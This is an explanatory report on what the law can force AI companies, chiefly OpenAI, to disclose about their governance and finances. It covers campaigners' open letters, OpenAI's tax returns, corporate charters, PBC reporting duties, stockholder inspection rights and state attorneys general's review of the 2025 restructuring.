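# Public disclosure of AI companies' governance and finances: what is demanded and what the law can compel

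## What the public is asking AI companies to disclose

In company law, disclosure means releasing facts about a business that its managers might prefer to keep secret, such as who holds the shares, who can dismiss the directors, how much money comes in and where it goes. In the United States, the heaviest duties fall on companies that sell shares to the public. Charities have separate duties that come with their tax exemption. A private company, which sells shares only to a limited group of investors, can keep nearly all of this information confidential. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, grew very large as private companies. Anthropic filed a public prospectus in October 2026, while OpenAI's is still a confidential draft.

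Most of the public argument has been about OpenAI, because it began as a charity and a charity still controls it.

### Owning a company and controlling it

A nonprofit has no owners. It must spend what it earns on its stated purpose, and its board members cannot take a share. It can, however, own a for-profit business. According to the Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, outside investors in such a subsidiary typically get a share of the profits but no seat on the board and no vote on who sits there, because either would look like a conflict of interest. In 2019, OpenAI also limited investors' returns in its capped-profit company, and anything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit.

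A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. However, Dorff and Whitmer (2025), in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, point out that Delaware law lets a PBC's board choose profit over purpose. (Both campaigned against OpenAI's original plans, though Dorff also teaches business law and has written a book on PBCs.) Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares Google (an ordinary for-profit corporation), OpenAI, and Anthropic (a PBC with a trust attached), and concludes that all three settle conflicts in favor of financial interest.

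A control right is a legal power to appoint or remove directors, or to approve or block a decision. It may or may not come with a share of the profits. Its value depends on the legal form of the business, and much of the OpenAI dispute is about this. Until October 2025, OpenAI's business was a limited liability company (LLC), managed by a separate entity that the nonprofit wholly owned. The LLC's operating agreement, the contract that sets its internal rules, put the duty to the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. A controlling stockholder in a corporation normally has much less power. It can vote on who the directors are and on fundamental transactions such as a merger, and can sometimes remove directors.

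Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by lawyers, academics and former OpenAI employees, pointed out that if the nonprofit fires a PBC director for favoring profit in some decision, the replacement will have the same legal duty to balance profit against other interests, and might have to make the same choice on the same facts. So "the nonprofit remains in control" can be true and still leave out most of what a critic would want to know.

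### OpenAI from 2015 to 2025

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. They worried that Google would be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Not For Private Gain (2025) reports in its first open letter that donors gave $130.5 million. By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had decided that donations would never pay for the computing power they needed, and they set up the capped-profit company under the nonprofit's control. In May 2023 Altman still told Congress that this arrangement kept OpenAI focused on its mission.

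In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation (PBC) run the business, while the nonprofit would hold shares in it and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and it completed the restructuring on October 28. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the board of the new OpenAI Group PBC and owns about 26% of it. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, valued that stake at approximately $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). Microsoft, the largest outside backer, received 27%, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring on conditions set out in the restructuring agreements. Not For Private Gain credits those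 conditions with most of the improvements on the 2024 plan.

### Two letters, two addressees

The first open letter went to those two attorneys general on April 17, 2025. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer, whose duties include policing charities. Delaware's had authority because the nonprofit is incorporated there, and California's because its assets are there. More than 30 people signed the letter, including nine former OpenAI employees, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. They wanted the officials to demand answers to 13 questions and then stop the restructuring.

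Some of the 13 questions were about the board's reasoning: what alternatives the directors had analyzed; what had changed between Altman's testimony in May 2023 and September 2024 to turn safeguards into obstacles; and whether the board had approved a funding round in which investors made their money conditional on the restructuring, and what it had known when it did. Others were about the directors' conflicts of interest and whether any of them would receive shares. The rest were about who would sit on the PBC's board under the plan, who would have recourse if the company did something plainly harmful, and who would own AGI. The signatories also wanted the officials to request OpenAI's internal analyses of what profits above the cap might be worth.

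They drew up a table of six safeguards in OpenAI's existing structure and tried to fill in what would happen to each. Three entries were some version of "no". The entry for the profit caps was "rumored no", and the entries for the board's independence and one of OpenAI's founding promises were "unknown". These gaps seem significant to me because the people filling in the table were several professors of corporate law, working with former employees.

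OpenAI answered through a spokesperson, whose statement is quoted in full in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025). The spokesperson said that the nonprofit "will be strengthened" and would grow with the company, and that the for-profit would be a PBC like Anthropic and xAI. This left the 13 questions largely unanswered. OpenAI did reply formally to an official, California's attorney general, whom a separate group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations had petitioned on April 9. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to him on May 15, complained of "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus.

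The campaigners may still have moved the outcome. Dorff and Whitmer note that OpenAI attributed its May reversal to concerns from the attorneys general and civil society. But a change of plan is a different thing from an explanation of the plan, and the second open letter, on August 4, 2025, was about explanation. This one went to OpenAI itself. According to Encode (2025), an advocacy group whose general counsel helped to organize it, more than 100 people and organizations signed at the start; Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, later counted more than 10,000 signatures. In substance the seven questions were:

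1. Will OpenAI keep its legal duty to put the charitable mission ahead of profit?
2. Will the nonprofit keep its power over the company?
3. Do the nonprofit's directors stand to gain financially from the restructuring?
4. What happens to the caps on investors' profits, and to the promise that the excess would benefit humanity?
5. Does OpenAI intend to commercialize AGI if it builds it?
6. Will it stand by its Charter, the 2018 statement of principles in which it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first?
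7. What are the terms of the operating agreement between the nonprofit and its for-profit subsidiary?

The signatories argued that the public is owed these disclosures because they are "legal beneficiaries of your charitable mission", as Al-Sibai quotes them in *Top AI Experts Concerned That OpenAI Has Betrayed Humankind*. Their reasoning is that a charity holds its assets for its beneficiaries, and OpenAI's founding documents name all of humanity as the beneficiary, so everyone has a stake in how the assets are handled. Encode added that nobody can judge whether OpenAI is meeting its legal obligations without knowing what they are.

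This is a strong moral claim, and thousands of people signed on to it, but it is weaker as a legal claim. When a charity's beneficiaries are the public at large, they generally have no right of their own to read its contracts or sue over its decisions; the attorney general acts for them. The April signatories plainly understood this, since they addressed the attorneys general as the people with the power to protect the public's interest.

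OpenAI appears never to have answered the seven questions one by one. Its closest public reply was Taylor (2025), *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, which repeated on September 11 that the nonprofit would keep control and added that its stake would exceed $100 billion. On August 19, a process server brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Tyler Johnston, whose watchdog group The Midas Project had co-organized the August letter. The subpoena was part of OpenAI's court fight with Musk and, unlike the letter, was legally enforceable. According to Johnston's account in The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, it demanded all communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits critical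 of the company received subpoenas, which they called overly broad and intimidating.

Some of the seven questions now have answers. The profit caps are gone. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the PBC's directors. Microsoft has access to OpenAI's technology, including AGI, through 2032. The duty to the mission survives in full only for "safety and security" decisions, and Not For Private Gain (2026) complains that OpenAI has never published its interpretation of that phrase. Much of what is now known about the directors' finances came out of the Musk lawsuit. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaigners' scorecard from October 2026, puts Altman's personal stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion.

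### What kind of information, and by what route

The demands fall into three groups. The first is about the relationship between the nonprofit and the company, specifically what each owes the other, whether the same people sit on both boards, and whether the nonprofit has any staff to supervise the much larger company. The second is about control rights. The third is about finances, meaning revenue and losses, who put money in and on what terms, and which insiders profit.

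At OpenAI, control of the board is separate from the size of a shareholder's stake, whereas in an ordinary company votes follow shares. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, explain that the Foundation's power over the board comes from special Class N stock, so it could sell its entire 26% stake and still choose the directors. A list of shareholdings would show Microsoft at the top but would not show who appoints the board. Aguilar and Bracy belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofits that opposed the restructuring. They now want the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of share sales, to delay OpenAI's stock market listing until the company has explained risks such as this split between ownership and control to investors.

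The public record shows more about the OpenAI Foundation's finances than about its control over OpenAI. A tax filing that appeared in December 2026 put the Foundation's holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, eleven months earlier. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) breaks this down into $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to further shares. Based on the total, IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) ranks the Foundation as the largest charity in the United States by assets. No comparable disclosure exists for the Foundation's power over safety. Nearly all of Not For Private Gain's September 2026 requests concern that power: the contract language that defines the Foundation's approval rights, the board resolution that sets out what its safety committee may do, the money and people that committee has,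 the occasions on which it has delayed a model, and whether the Foundation's rights would survive a stock market listing.

Several bodies of law can force companies to disclose this kind of information. They differ in who can use them (anyone, a shareholder, an official, or a party to a lawsuit), what triggers them (a calendar date, a sale of shares, or a suspicion of wrongdoing), who sees the result, and what happens to a company that refuses. The August letter is a useful baseline. Anyone could sign it, no triggering event was needed, and a reply would have been public, but OpenAI faced only some bad press for refusing. The April letter was an attempt to use an attorney general's powers, and its signatories accepted that an attorney general who demands an answer may get a complete one and not publish it.

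"Disclosed" can mean three different things, depending on who receives the information. Public disclosure is available to anyone. For example, Lévesque cites Anthropic's amended registration statement of November 2026 for an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year. Investor disclosure goes only to people with a stake in the company. OpenAI's old operating agreement was of this kind. The company's website described it as binding on every investor and employee, but in May 2025 outsiders had only the excerpts that OpenAI chose to quote. Regulator-only disclosure goes to an official body. On October 14, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, served OpenAI and Anthropic with demands for documents on their safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. The two companies must respond to the commission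 but do not have to show anything to the people who signed the letters.

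## Tax returns, charters and company registers

Some public records exist whether or not anyone suspects a company of wrongdoing. A US charity files a tax return every year, and a corporation files a charter to come into existence. Anyone may read either one. OpenAI has a charity at the top, so there are returns for every year since 2016. Anthropic has no such charity and files no such return. Until its prospectus came out, its Delaware charter was almost the only official document about the company that outsiders could read.

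### How Form 990 works

Form 990 is the yearly return that US tax-exempt organizations file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS uses it mainly to check that a charity still qualifies for its exemption, but section 6104 of the tax code also makes it public. A charity must show its last three returns to anyone who asks, and the IRS releases the electronic files in bulk. A charity that refuses owes $20 a day, up to $10,000 per return. A charity that fails to file for three years in a row automatically loses its exemption.

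The returns come out late. A charity whose tax year is the calendar year must file by May 15 of the following year, but it can get six more months on request. OpenAI tends to use the extension. Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, a page on a site that republishes charity filings, dates the 2018 return to November 15, 2019. Altman signed OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 on November 17, 2025, the last day allowed because the 15th was a Saturday. An event in January 2024 could therefore stay out of the returns for 22 months.

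Most of the form covers the charity's own income, spending and programs. The useful parts for questions of control are Schedule R (related organizations), Schedule L (transactions with insiders) and the pay tables, which list what the charity paid each person separately from what its related organizations paid. Public charities may withhold the schedule of donors' names from readers, and since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, California cannot routinely collect those names either.

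### OpenAI's returns from 2016 to 2025

ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a page in the news organization's database of charity returns, has the figures for every year up to 2024.

| Year | Contributions | Total expenses | Net assets at year end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | $2.6 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $7.1 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | $2.2 million |
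| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million | $30.8 million |
| 2020 | $2.7 million | $13.0 million | $21.3 million |
| 2021 | $3,066 | $1.4 million | $19.9 million |
| 2022 | $1,611 | $1.3 million | $18.6 million |
| 2023 | $5.0 million | $2.9 million | $21.1 million |
| 2024 | $4,433 | $7.8 million | $14.0 million |

The contributions for the first four years add up to $130.5 million, the same total that the campaigners gave in their letter to the attorneys general. Until 2019 the charity was the whole of OpenAI, and its returns from that time show the pay of several leading researchers, including the $1.9 million that Ilya Sutskever, the research director, earned in 2016. After OpenAI set up the capped-profit company, the charity's expenses fell from $51.5 million to $3.3 million in a year, although the work had not shrunk. In the 2020 return, which Siviq reproduces, OpenAI explained that it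 had contributed assets to OpenAI LP, "its controlled affiliate". The affiliate's spending was recorded in separate accounts. In 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, the charity took in $1,611 in contributions.

By 2024 it had one employee. Its main expense was $7.6 million in grants, and nearly two thirds of that went to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, which OpenAI called "superalignment".

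OpenAI reported in its tax return for 2024 that the charity's members elect its directors, and that the members are the directors. The board therefore chooses its own successors, and nobody outside it has a vote.

The pay tables show that the charity itself paid the people listed $12,933 in 2024, all of it to its treasurer. Related organizations paid them another $1.55 million, of which about $971,000 went to the eight directors other than Altman. Every related organization in the return is part of the for-profit business, so the business was paying the people whose job was to supervise it. OpenAI counted all eight as independent. The IRS's definition allows this because reasonable fees for serving as a director don't count against independence.

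Altman received $65,638 and some benefits. Salaries are a small part of what people at an AI company stand to gain. OpenAI disclosed that three of the twelve people listed had received profits interests from a related organization, which entitle the holder to a share of future gains. The form calls for names and amounts, but OpenAI gave neither, explaining that under IRS guidance the interests had a liquidation value of $0 on the day of the grant. This treatment is standard because an interest in future gains pays nothing if the company closes the same day, but the return therefore gives no amount for what may be the largest form of compensation in it.

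Schedule L has a similar gap. ProPublica flags conflict-of-interest transactions in the returns for 2016 and 2017. For 2024 OpenAI answered "no" to every question about business deals with directors, their relatives, or companies in which they hold more than 35%. That answer and the campaigners' estimate that Altman has more than $2 billion in companies that do business with OpenAI can both be correct. If OpenAI's operating company signs a contract with a firm in which Altman has a 10% stake, Schedule L does not cover it, because the charity is not a party to the contract and the stake is below the 35% threshold.

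The 2024 tax return of OpenAI's charity shows zero on the balance sheet lines for investments, even though the charity held an interest in the for-profit business, which investors had valued at $157 billion that October. OpenAI described the charity's interest as "a small investment interest" plus a right to all profits above the investors' caps.

A year later the same charity was the largest in the country. The New York Times obtained its newest return, for 2025, the first since the restructuring, and reported on it on December 1, 2026, thirteen months after the restructuring closed. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and made about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organizations that year. Nearly all of the growth in its assets came from putting a value on its rights in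 the business. Some of the difference between the two returns is real, because the Foundation exchanged one set of rights for another, but the old rights were surely worth something.

The 2025 return also lists $26.8 billion of share rights, presumably the warrant that the Foundation received in the restructuring. The warrant gives it a right to more shares if the stock rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) complained that OpenAI had not disclosed how many shares this meant, so nobody could judge whether the public had got a fair price for giving up the profits above the caps. If the figure is for the warrant, readers now have OpenAI's own valuation, which campaigners had wanted, but they still cannot check it without the number of shares.

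Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains why the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity after the restructuring. Some commentators had speculated that it had become a private foundation, the category for charities that usually depend on one family or company. The distinction matters for disclosure because private foundations file a different return, Form 990-PF, with their donors' names open to the public. They also face limits on how much of a business they can own.

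### The changing mission statement

Form 990 begins with a space for the charity's mission. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) lists six wordings that OpenAI has used there. In 2016 and 2017, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". It had dropped that sentence by 2018. The 2020 version mentioned helping the world build "safe AI technology". In the 2023 version, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The full 2024 version is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

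Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed that OpenAI had dropped "safely" from the mission statement in its tax return. Writing in Claims Journal, he takes the change as an explicit signal that OpenAI now ranks profits above the safety of its products. One line of a tax form is weak evidence for that claim. The new wording is almost the same as the mission in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, and OpenAI described the work of its safety committee elsewhere in the same return. OpenAI had also added "safely" fairly late, although earlier versions of the mission had the word "safe".

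Ebrahim's other argument is better. He thinks it will be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety when neither organization's stated mission mentions it. But the directors' duties come from the charter and the restructuring agreements, and these require the PBC's directors to consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security. To my mind the more telling deletion is the phrase about financial return, because it matches what actually happened to the business. (The usual version of this story has another mistake in it. Gioino calls the 2024 return the last one that OpenAI filed as a nonprofit, but the Foundation is still a nonprofit and still files.)

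### What is missing from the returns

Schedule R of OpenAI's 2024 return lists thirteen related companies. They include OpenAI GP LLC, through which the charity controlled the rest; the holding and operating companies below it; and subsidiaries in Ireland, Singapore, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada. The schedule gives an address, a parent and the same description, "Research and Technology", for each company, but the columns for income, assets and percentage ownership are blank. OpenAI ticked boxes to report that related companies had performed services for the charity, shared facilities with it and reimbursed its expenses, but gave no amounts.

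Those columns leave out nearly all of the business. In June 2026 somebody leaked the for-profit's accounts for 2025. The Deep Dive (2026) reported from them that OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in one year, mostly for cloud computing and related services, and spent $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. Form 990 would not have required OpenAI to publish either number. A charity also doesn't have to attach its subsidiaries' contracts, so the operating agreement that the campaigners asked for would not appear in a tax return.

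The information in a return is also self-reported. An officer signs the return under penalty of perjury, but the IRS does not verify it before releasing it. In its 2024 return, OpenAI answered "yes" when asked whether it had followed a written policy on joint ventures, but stated in the explanatory notes that it has no such policy. It also answered that it had no independently audited financial statements for the year, either of its own or as part of a group.

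OpenAI used to offer a little more than the law required. Charities must describe how they make their governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements available. In its 2020 return, according to Siviq, OpenAI answered "Documents available upon request." Its answer for 2024 was "No documents available to the public except as required by law." Charity Navigator's *Openai Inc* page warns donors to proceed with caution, based on press coverage of California's investigation.

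### What a corporate charter reveals

Anyone can order a copy of a Delaware corporation's charter, formally its certificate of incorporation, from the state for a fee. The charter must give the company's name, its registered agent, how many shares of each class the company may issue, and any special powers that a class has. It does not have to name stockholders. Delaware also collects a yearly report with the directors' names, and Nevada collects a yearly list of officers and directors, but neither state collects financial accounts. Companies do not file their bylaws, agreements among investors or commercial contracts with either state.

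A limited liability company has to disclose even less. Its certificate of formation can be a few lines long, and the important terms go into the operating agreement, which nobody has to file. This is why the signatories of the August 2025 letter had to ask OpenAI for that agreement. When OpenAI turned the business into a corporation less than three months later, it had to put some of the equivalent terms into a public charter. The restructuring therefore made more information about the nonprofit's control public, although it also weakened that control.

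Lawyers at Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's new charter in November 2025. It contains the mission-only rule for safety and security decisions and gives the Foundation the right to approve changes that would weaken its powers. Only the Foundation can appoint directors, but stockholders can also remove them by a two-thirds vote, as long as stockholders other than the Foundation remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. OpenAI's public statements had not emphasized this removal power. The lawyers worry that investors could use it against directors who take the mission more seriously than the investors would like.

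The charter omits other terms, including the number of shares under the warrant and the full powers of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Those powers are apparently set out in a board consent dated September 15, 2024, which OpenAI has not published. The promise to help a safety-conscious rival is also missing. It appears only in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which despite its name is not a corporate charter. Not For Private Gain points out that the promise would have to be in the certificate of incorporation to bind the company.

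### The report that a PBC owes its stockholders

Delaware requires one extra report from a public benefit corporation (PBC), a statement to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must cover the board's objectives, the standards the board chose for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. A company's charter or bylaws can require it to report more often, use an outside standard, or publish the statement, but Delaware law does not require any of these.

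Delaware, where both OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, does not require a PBC to report every year to its stockholders and the public, though Ebrahim writes that a PBC must. Many other states do have such a rule for their benefit corporations. OpenAI must publish an annual report only because the attorneys general insisted on it, and Not For Private Gain (2026) noted in September that the first was due soon.

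A duty to publish may not achieve much by itself. The legal scholar J. Haskell Murray checked early benefit corporations in states that required them to publish reports, and found in 2015 that fewer than one in ten had complied. Most states attach no penalty to the duty, though Minnesota can strip a company of its benefit corporation status for failing to file. Murray's companies were mostly small and new, and a company with OpenAI's legal department is unlikely to miss a deadline. His figure is therefore a poor guide to whether a large AI company would report, but a better guide to how much the duty is enforced.

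### Stockholders' right to inspect, and to sue

Under Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, any stockholder, however small their holding, can also demand to see the company's books and records for a "proper purpose", meaning one reasonably related to their interest as a stockholder. Investigating suspected mismanagement counts if there is some credible evidence for it. If the company refuses or does not answer within five business days, the stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to order the inspection.

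The value of this right depended on what "books and records" meant, and until 2025 the statute had no definition. Where a company kept thin minutes, judges sometimes ordered it to hand over directors' emails and even text messages. In March 2025 Delaware's legislature amended the law. It now has a list, which is mostly formal documents:

- the charter, the bylaws and recent communications to stockholders
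- minutes of board and committee meetings, and the materials that directors received for them
- annual financial statements for the last three years
- questionnaires about directors' independence

A stockholder must describe their purpose and the records they want "with reasonable particularity", and the records must be specifically related to the purpose. If a company has no minutes or financial statements, a court can order it to produce the functional equivalent. To get any other records, a stockholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential.

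Even the records on the shorter list would answer many of the campaigners' questions. Board minutes and materials are the place to look for what OpenAI's directors considered before approving the restructuring. But the campaigners are not stockholders. Many startups have employees waive their inspection rights when they receive stock. Large investors usually negotiate their own access to information and have little reason to share it. The company can also impose confidentiality conditions on the records it hands over, so they normally become public only if a lawsuit follows and a court leaves them unsealed.

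The right to sue over the public benefit is narrower still. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can bring a claim that a PBC's directors failed to balance profit against the benefit. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, 2% was worth about $10 billion. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. Listing would therefore lower OpenAI's threshold by a factor of several thousand, a consequence of going public that I think is underrated. Such a case would still not be easy to win, because courts defer to directors who were informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment could have approved the decision. The directors also owe no duty to members of the public who might benefit.

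### How xAI stopped being a benefit corporation

Elon Musk's xAI incorporated in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. State records show that it had ended that status by May 9, 2024, but it did not announce this. In April 2025, OpenAI's spokesperson still cited xAI as a fellow PBC. CNBC reported the change in August 2025, while Musk was accusing OpenAI in court of abandoning its mission.

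The document was in a public register throughout that time, but the state had no duty to announce it, and few people outside a company have a reason to keep checking its filings. After the change, xAI's directors no longer had to weigh a public benefit against returns, and the company no longer had to produce Nevada's yearly benefit report. Nevada also gives stockholders weaker inspection rights than Delaware, since only holders of at least 15% of the shares can inspect a company's books of account.

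### Company accounts in the United Kingdom

British law requires much more of private companies. Each one must file annual accounts with Companies House, the national register, within nine months of the end of its financial year, and anyone can download them for free. Smaller companies can leave out some detail. Late filing costs a company up to £1,500, or double that if it is late two years running, and directors who fail to file commit a criminal offense.

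A company must also name the people with significant control over it. This covers anyone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes, or who can appoint or remove a majority of the board. The second test is unusually relevant to AI companies because it would cover a control right like the OpenAI Foundation's. The rule is weaker where the parent is an unlisted foreign company. The British subsidiary must then look for an individual who controls the parent, and if there is none, it can declare that it has nobody to register. This could easily happen where control rests with a US charity that has no owners and whose board elects its own members. The company must normally also identify its ultimate controlling party in the notes to its accounts.

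A subsidiary's accounts can include figures that its listed parent does not report. The 2019 accounts of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, showed a loss of £477 million on turnover of £266 million, and recorded that its parent had written off £1.1 billion of debt. Alphabet, Google's listed parent company, did not give such figures for DeepMind in its own reports. But DeepMind's turnover came from other companies in the group, so its spending is a more reliable figure than its profit or loss, which depended on what Alphabet chose to pay it.

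OpenAI UK Ltd is one of the thirteen companies listed in Schedule R, but the boxes for its income and assets are empty. Although the company has to file accounts in the UK, these cover only the British subsidiary and do not show what the whole group earns or owes.

### The US register of beneficial owners

For a few years the United States seemed to be building its own national register. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in January 2021, required companies to report their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control an interest even if someone else's name is on the paperwork. The reports were to go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the Treasury. The disclosure was always regulator-only, open to law enforcement agencies and some banks.

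In March 2025, the bureau exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there must still report their owners, and they can leave out owners who are US persons. The exemption made no difference to the big AI companies, because the Act already excused charities and any business with an office in the United States, more than 20 full-time employees there and over $5 million in US sales. It mattered more for the small shell companies through which some investors hold their shares, since many of those would have had to name the people who own or control them. New York's AI safety law requires a separate ownership statement from developers.

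## What attorneys general can demand from a charity that controls an AI company

A state attorney general can ask a charity questions beyond the fixed list covered by tax returns and state registers, and can demand the contracts, board papers and valuations behind the answers. This power applies to OpenAI because a charity controls the company.

### Why a charity answers to the attorney general

A charity has no stockholders who could sue its directors for wasting its money, and the public generally can't sue either, so US states let the attorney general act for the beneficiaries. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the beneficiaries in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, therefore acts for people worldwide, though she answers to the voters of a state with about a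 million people.

In California, the power comes from the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, which Attorney General Rob Bonta cited in his *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI. The Act makes the attorney general responsible for supervising charitable trusts, ensuring that charities follow their articles of incorporation, and protecting their assets. It covers nonprofits from other states if they do business or hold assets in California, as OpenAI's nonprofit does.

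The power to protect the charity's assets matters most here, because it lets an attorney general ask about the company's finances, which a private company can normally refuse to discuss. OpenAI's articles irrevocably dedicate everything the charity owns to its charitable purpose. The charity may sell or exchange its property, but it has to get fair value and use the proceeds for the same purpose. To judge whether the charity was getting fair value for its rights in the business, an official had to ask what the business was worth, how much profit it might make above the investors' caps, and how much a buyer would pay for control of it.

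### From news reports to a signed agreement

A review often starts with a notice. California's own charities must normally notify the attorney general at least 20 days before they dispose of nearly all their assets. OpenAI gave formal notice on October 10 and 13, 2025, about two weeks before its restructuring closed, but both reviews were already well under way. Jennings had begun hers on October 9, 2024, in reaction to news of OpenAI's plans. Bonta described his investigation as a year and a half long in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Neither official had to wait for a complaint or for evidence of wrongdoing.

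Under the California Act, the attorney general can order the charity, or anyone who deals with it, to produce its papers under oath, and the order has the force of a subpoena. Bonta's staff also asked for information by letter. On December 6, 2024, Christopher Lamerdin, a deputy attorney general, wrote to OpenAI asking for its restructuring plan, how it intended to transfer assets out of the nonprofit, and what those assets were worth (The Markup, 2025). Campaigners asked for some of the same information in their public letters of 2025, but Lamerdin's office, unlike the campaigners, could go to court if OpenAI ignored the request.

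OpenAI wrote to Bonta on May 15, 2025, in the middle of this process, to reply to an April 9 petition from a coalition of nonprofits and other groups. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, the coalition asked for an assessment of the full market value of the nonprofit's assets and for the transfer of that value to independent nonprofits. California had set a precedent in the 1990s, when Blue Cross of California became a for-profit business and the state made it endow two new foundations with more than $3 billion. Fred Blackwell, the San Francisco Foundation's head, put the nonprofit's assets in OpenAI at over $300 billion. That seems too high, since investors then valued the whole company at $300 billion, including their own share.

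OpenAI answered that it was complying with the law and would continue to. Its reply was stronger than it would have been in April, because ten days earlier it had dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control. According to *What OpenAI told California’s attorney general*, investors had reportedly balked at that control after the board briefly fired Altman in November 2023. OpenAI wrote the letter for Bonta, and the public can read it only because a journalist obtained a copy.

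An attorney general's office rarely has anyone who can value an AI company, so Jennings hired independent counsel and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to analyze the transaction. A valuer has to compare the value of what the charity gives up (here, all the profit above the caps and its control of the old company) with the value of what it gets (a 26% stake, a warrant for more shares, and the special voting stock). Both values depend on how OpenAI does in the next decade or two, so Moelis must have relied on some debatable forecasts. Jennings did not object to the deal, and presumably Moelis gave her no strong reason to. But her announcement contains none of the bank's figures, and the public still doesn't know what anyone independent thought the old rights were worth.

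The threat of a lawsuit is behind every one of these steps. An attorney general generally has to ask a judge to block a transaction, remove directors or recover money. Even a case that OpenAI expected to win would have been expensive, because new investment depended on finishing the restructuring. The attorneys general also had reason to avoid a trial, since they could have lost it, so the two sides bargained. The Delaware Department of Justice credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta for OpenAI's change of plan in May 2025, and both offices then spent months on the terms of the new plan. Bonta's office signed the memorandum on October 27, and Jennings announced her Statement of No Objection, with largely the same conditions, a day later.

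### Class N stock and the safety committee

Most of the memorandum is about control rights. Under it, the OpenAI Foundation's Class N stock gives it the "sole power and authority" to appoint the PBC's directors, but only "the power and authority" to remove them. This difference is consistent with the PBC's charter, under which a two-thirds majority of stockholders can also remove directors.

While the Foundation holds the Class N stock, the PBC also needs its written approval to do any of the following:

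- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- change the statement of its mission in the charter
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create other stock that can vote on the election of directors, with an exception for Class B shares in acquisitions and similar deals
- change the charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder

The listed rights cover only decisions about the company's structure, not its budget, prices, supplier contracts or deals with insiders. The Foundation's board can give up the Class N stock whenever it chooses, and the Foundation would then lose these rights.

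The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. Its chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the PBC's board, but he may attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Under the memorandum, the committee can make the PBC reduce a risk, or stop the release of a model even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice. Because the models belong to the PBC, the committee's power over them has to come from a contract between the two organizations. Paragraph 9 of the memorandum requires one that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security, "consistent with current practice".

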